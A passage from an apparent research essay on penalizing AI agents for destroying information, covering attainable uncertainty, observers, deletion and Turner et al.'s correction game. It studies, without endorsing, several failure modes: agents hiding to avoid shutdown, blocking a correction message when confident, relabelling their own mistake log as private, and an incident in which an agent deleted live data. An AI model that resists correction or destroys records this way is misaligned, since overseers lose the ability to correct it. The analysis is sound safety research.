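### Charging for lost chances to learn

An obvious way to penalize the loss of evidence is to measure how much the agent could still learn and penalize any fall in it. With history h and a fixed number of steps left, that amount is

G(h) = H(F | h) − U(h)

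where H(F | h) is the agent's present uncertainty and U(h) is its attainable uncertainty. Before the agent does anything, G is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Overwriting the entry makes it 1 − 1 = 0, so the penalty is 1 bit, as it should be.

But reading the log makes G 0 − 0 = 0, since an agent that knows F has nothing left to learn about it. The agent therefore receives the same penalty for reading the log as for destroying it. If the designer calculates G for a colleague instead, the agent receives this penalty for telling her F.

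The problem disappears if the penalty applies to U alone:

LOSS(h, a) = max(E[U after a] − E[U after ∅], 0)

Both branches must have the same number of steps left, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step, as in the stepwise inaction baseline. Looking leaves U at 0, so it incurs no penalty. Overwriting raises U from 0 to 1 bit.

| Action | AUP over beliefs | Relative reachability over beliefs | Fall in what the agent can still learn | Rise in the agent's attainable uncertainty | Rise in an uninformed colleague's attainable uncertainty |
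|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the entry | 0 | 4/7 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Overwrite it unread | 1/2 | 3/7 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Overwrite it after looking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

AUP over beliefs and the rise in the agent's attainable uncertainty are zero in the same rows here, but they can differ when evidence is weak. Suppose a parcel arrived with probability 0.9, and the only evidence is a note from a neighbour who is right 80% of the time. Even if the note says that no parcel came, the probability that it did is still 0.69, so the best report is "arrived" either way. Burning the note therefore doesn't change the attainable value of a correct report, and AUP gives no penalty, but attainable uncertainty rises by about 0.1 bits. Penalizing that rise seems right, because the note could still change the best report if a second neighbour also says that no parcel came.

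The new penalty counts only losses, so it doesn't discourage an agent from watching a tape that the recorder is about to wipe. But it also doesn't discourage an agent from collecting far more information than it should, for example by installing cameras everywhere. Penalizing only losses caused a problem with AUP too, where it let an agent hide to avoid shutdown. The penalty on information loss would therefore have to supplement a general side-effect penalty.

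It also inherits the weaknesses of the stepwise baseline, which gives an agent no reason to restore a lost entry and little reason to spare evidence that was about to decay.

### Whose uncertainty

As with AUP, basing the penalty on the agent's own knowledge lets it destroy any record it has read. Basing it on a colleague's attainable uncertainty gives the agent a better incentive, because it can then overwrite the log without a penalty only if it first copies the entry to somewhere she can read it. With the blood sample, the agent would have to write down the test result for her.

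Attainable uncertainty still doesn't account for misplaced trust. Suppose she is 99% sure that any log entry is right, and the agent overwrites the entry with 0. The entropy of her belief after reading it is only 0.08 bits, while a calculation that allows for the overwrite gives 1 bit. One can also score her belief by −log₂ of the probability she gives to the truth. Her score is then 0.01 bits when F is 0 and 6.64 bits when F is 1, an average of about 3.3 bits. On this measure, the misleading entry is worse for her than a blank one, which would leave her at 1 bit.

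*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) describes much of what such a penalty needs. The agent sees the whole state and also knows what an observer, who sees only part of the state, has seen. The agent's reward can depend on the observer's belief about a target variable that the designer chooses, such as the agent's goal or next action. In one version, the penalty grows as the observer's belief gets further from certainty in the true value, so it would penalize a confident mistake.

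A designer could make F the target variable, but two gaps would remain. First, the observer is passive, so the reward depends on what she believes now, not on what she could learn by checking the log. Second, the agent sees everything, so it always knows the contents of the entry it overwrites. Lepers and colleagues also have to assume how the observer interprets what she sees, and in their model she expects the agent to pursue a particular goal with occasional mistakes. If she thinks this goal would never lead the agent to alter the log, she will take a forged entry as genuine.

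The designer also has to decide whom to count as an observer. At PocketOS, a penalty that counted only Railway's engineers, or only the user who gave the agent its task, would have missed most of the harm to the rental firms. Defining observers by their access may be more practical than naming them. For instance, an observer could be anyone who has the firm's ordinary login and needs an answer within a day, which would also cover an employee who joins next month.

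With several observers and facts, the penalty becomes a weighted sum:

LOSS(h, a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · max(E[Uᵢⱼ after a] − E[Uᵢⱼ after ∅], 0)

where i is the observer, j is the fact and wᵢⱼ is the weight for that pair. Taking the maximum separately for each pair prevents an agent from paying for a deleted booking by telling someone the weather.

### Which facts

If the penalty covers every fact, trivial details dominate it. A 50 KB photograph can hold up to 400,000 bits of information. At one point per bit, deleting an unwanted snapshot could incur the same penalty as overwriting 400,000 entries about parcels. A robot vacuuming a floor would be penalized for losing the position of every grain of dust.

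A designer could reduce this imbalance by protecting the answers to random yes-or-no questions about the world, much as AUP uses random rewards. Suppose a coin toss sets the answer for each combination of photograph and parcel fact. Someone who knows F but has lost the photograph has almost 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Someone who has the photograph but has lost F is uncertain only if the two possible values of F give different answers, which happens half the time, so the average loss is half a bit. Losing the photograph therefore counts about twice as much as losing the parcel entry, instead of 400,000 times as much.

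But random questions still don't reflect what people care about, so a penalty based on them would protect a photograph of a wall nearly as much as a photograph of a missing child. The remaining option is to list the facts that matter, such as who has booked which car, but general side-effect penalties were supposed to save that labour. The list could at least be short and apply to many tasks, since a company's bookings, payments and access logs matter whatever the agent is doing.

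Lists can also miss relationships between facts. Suppose two parcels each had an independent, even chance of arriving, and the only record shows whether both or neither arrived, as opposed to just one. Burning the record leaves the uncertainty about each parcel at 1 bit but raises the uncertainty about the pair from 1 bit to 2. The penalty would be zero unless the designer had listed "both or neither arrived" as a separate fact.

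Leaving facts out of the list would be less dangerous if the penalty on decisions covered the omitted facts. For example, AUP with an auxiliary reward for handing over the right car would protect any record that helps staff do so, even one the designer didn't know about. Combining listed facts with useful tasks seems more promising than using either alone.

### Privacy and deletion

Some information should be deleted. Suppose a customer asks a firm to delete her address and the law requires it to comply. The firm's attainable uncertainty about her address should then rise, and a penalty that treats that increase as damage would discourage the deletion.

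The designer can avoid this problem by setting the weight wᵢⱼ for the firm and the customer's address to zero after she requests the deletion. She still knows where she lives, so she loses no information. The weight for an auditor and the fact that a deletion took place can stay above zero, which gives the agent a reason to record when it deleted something and on whose authority, without keeping the address.

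When information is deleted on a routine schedule, such as security footage wiped after 30 days, the baseline can include the deletion. Doing nothing then leads to the same loss, so an agent that wipes the tape on day 30 receives no penalty. An agent that wipes it on day 2 is still penalized if a guard could have watched it before day 30.

However, an agent that can decide for itself which records are private could exempt the log of its own mistakes by classifying it as personal data. Someone other than the agent should therefore decide when to set a weight to zero, and the agent's belief that it has permission shouldn't be enough. In the PocketOS case, for example, the agent apparently believed that it was deleting only test data.

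### What it costs to compute

Computing U requires finding the best way to investigate, which is a planning problem in a POMDP. The designer needs a separate value for each pair of observer and fact, both after the action and after doing nothing. With 10 observers and 100 facts, that is 2,000 planning problems for a single proposed action.

The theory of ρ-POMDPs helps with each problem separately. Araya and colleagues prove that if ρ is convex, so is the value function, which lets a planner approximate it with linear pieces. Minus the entropy of a belief is convex, and finding U amounts to solving a ρ-POMDP that gives this reward only on the last step. But the penalty depends on the difference between two values of U, and the difference between two convex functions need not be convex, so an agent that plans with the penalty loses the guarantee. Lepers and colleagues report a similar difficulty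 with value functions based on an observer's beliefs, which are not convex in general and may even be discontinuous.

Solvers for belief-dependent rewards are improving. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) presents one that handles continuous quantities and refines its answer as it runs. But it plans with the agent's own beliefs, and an office full of people and files is far more complex than any problem anyone has solved exactly.

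A rough bound would often be enough. Any way of recovering a fact, such as restoring last night's backup and opening the bookings file, gives an upper limit on U, because the best investigation can't do worse. If the designer uses this limit for the branch after the action and assumes that U would otherwise have been 0, the calculated penalty can never be too small. It will sometimes be too large, for example when nobody could have learned the fact anyway. An agent could check such a bound before each deletion by confirming that there is a readable copy the deletion won't affect. This is close to what a careful administrator already does, and it takes much less computation than solving 2,000 planning problems.

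### When the hidden fact is the objective

The information most worth protecting may be what the agent is supposed to be doing. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) consider a designer who gives the agent an imperfect objective and corrects it later. They model this as an assistance game in which the agent can see everything except the true reward function. The agent learns nothing about that function until the human reveals it completely at a random time, and then follows the best policy for it.

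Their main result is that the best policy before the correction balances two things. One is the reward the agent expects now, averaged over the objectives it considers possible. The other is how well it will be able to pursue each of them once it knows which is right. If the human reveals the objective with probability p on every step, the agent should act as if its reward were

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*_R(s)]

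with a discount of (1 − p)γ instead of γ. The averages are over possible reward functions R, and V*_R(s) is the most the agent could earn from state s if R were the true one. Breaking a vase lowers V*_R for every R that involves an intact vase, so an agent that doesn't yet know the objective has a reason to leave the vase alone.

Turner and colleagues also write the solution in a form that looks like AUP, with a penalty for ending up in states from which the possible objectives are harder to pursue than if the agent had done nothing. The weight of the penalty is p/(1 − p), so it is about 0.11 if p is 0.1 and 1 if p is 0.5. The weight falls to 0 as p approaches 0, but they state that it grows without limit, and infer that AUP is more conservative when correction is further away. Unlike AUP, this form also rewards gains in ability. They acknowledge that they haven't derived AUP or any other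 existing method as a solution to their game.

The researchers tested how well AUP does by this standard in Options and Damage, two gridworlds from the original AUP experiments. For the first 10 steps, one agent followed AUP and another maximised only the stated reward. A correction then revealed the true objective, and the researchers calculated the total reward each agent could earn.

| Advantage of AUP over the ordinary agent | Options (box) | Damage (pacing person) |
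|---|---|---|
| Share of 1,000 random objectives on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Average advantage on random objectives | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Advantage when the true objective penalizes the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| Advantage when the true objective is the exact reverse | −2 | −20 |

AUP gained much when the side effect was bad and lost little when it was desirable. The researchers designed AUP to avoid these side effects, so the large gains are unsurprising. The small losses on the reversed objective are more interesting because they suggest that the agent could still pursue either objective. On random objectives in Damage, AUP usually did no better than break even, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

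### An agent that closes the channel

In this game, the agent's actions don't affect when the correction arrives. But real agents can delete an email, mute a notification or disable the account that a correction would come from. The record example then applies, with the objective as F and the human's message as M.

Suppose the designer wants either task A or task B, with equal probability, and is about to say which. The right task earns 1 point and the wrong one 0. An agent that lets the message through earns 1 point, while one that blocks it can only guess and earns half a point on average. Yet E[V*_R] is 1 in both cases, because each objective, taken separately, has a policy that earns the full point. V*_R assumes the agent already knows R, just as a full-state policy assumes it already knows what the log contained. An agent that uses the formula for R′ with a fixed p therefore incurs no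 penalty for blocking the message.

A planner that takes into account that blocking the message sets p to 0 would get this right. For such a planner, the ability to receive the message is worth

E[V*_R(s)] − max over π of E[V^π_R(s)]

where V^π_R(s) is what policy π earns under R and π has to be the same whatever R is. This value can't be negative, but it shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent is 95% sure that the designer wants task A, the message is worth only 0.05 points, and an agent that could save 0.1 points by not waiting would block it.

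Penalizing the agent for leaving uncertainty that it could have removed would add some protection. If it is 95% confident in task A, blocking the message leaves 0.29 bits of such uncertainty, so a penalty of 1 point per bit would make it wait. If it were wrongly certain of task A, the penalty would be zero because it would have no uncertainty to remove. To prevent this, the designer would have to calculate the penalty from a belief that the agent can't change, such as the designer's own estimate of how often agents misunderstand their instructions.

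Turner and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They warn that an agent trying to maximise its own ability may prevent people from correcting it so that it can better pursue its present objective. It might also wander so far away that nobody can reach it.

### Evidence in the state of the room

People also reveal what they want by how they leave things. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a household robot starts work in a place people have already arranged to suit themselves. If a fragile vase in the middle of a room is still intact, the occupant has probably been walking around it. The robot can infer that she cares about vases, even though she forgot to mention them.

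Their method considers what the resident, Alice, might have done over the T steps before the robot arrived. For each candidate reward function θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways she could have acted that end in the observed state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where τ is a possible history of her states and actions. The robot adopts the θ that makes s₀ most likely, adds it to its stated task and plans accordingly.

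In small test worlds, this robot avoided breaking a vase or stepping on a toy train, as did a robot with a relative reachability penalty. This robot also did things that the penalty discouraged, harvesting more apples after it found two in a basket and putting the last battery into a train that was about to stop. It failed to avoid the vase in a room where the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, because an intact vase there was no evidence that she had avoided it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered more routes, including some that passed the vase, and left the vase alone.

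These results depend on hand-written features and a perfect model of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of these with learned models and reproduced a skill in simulated robots from a single observed state. The state of a place can therefore hold a surprising amount of evidence about what people want, and an agent can erase that evidence by doing ordinary housework.

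*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that sees a carpet nobody has stepped on and can infer that it shouldn't step there either. Suppose there are four carpets and people avoid one of them. If a cleaning robot vacuums all four until they look untouched, it removes the difference, and anyone who relied on that difference now has 2 bits of uncertainty about which carpet to avoid. Relative reachability would hardly penalize this, because someone could restore the old pattern by walking over three of the carpets, just as someone could write the right value back into the log. A second robot that doesn't know about the cleaning may conclude that people avoid all four.

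An accident can mislead in the same way. Suppose Alice is equally likely to care about the vase or not, and that if she didn't care, she would have a 10% chance of breaking it each day. After 20 days, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares from 50% to 89%, which removes about half a bit of uncertainty. If the robot breaks the vase on its first day, a later robot that attributes the damage to Alice will conclude that she never cared. The more agents rearrange a house, the less a robot can learn from it about the people who live there, unless the agents' changes are recorded. A photograph taken before the robot started work would preserve much of this evidence.
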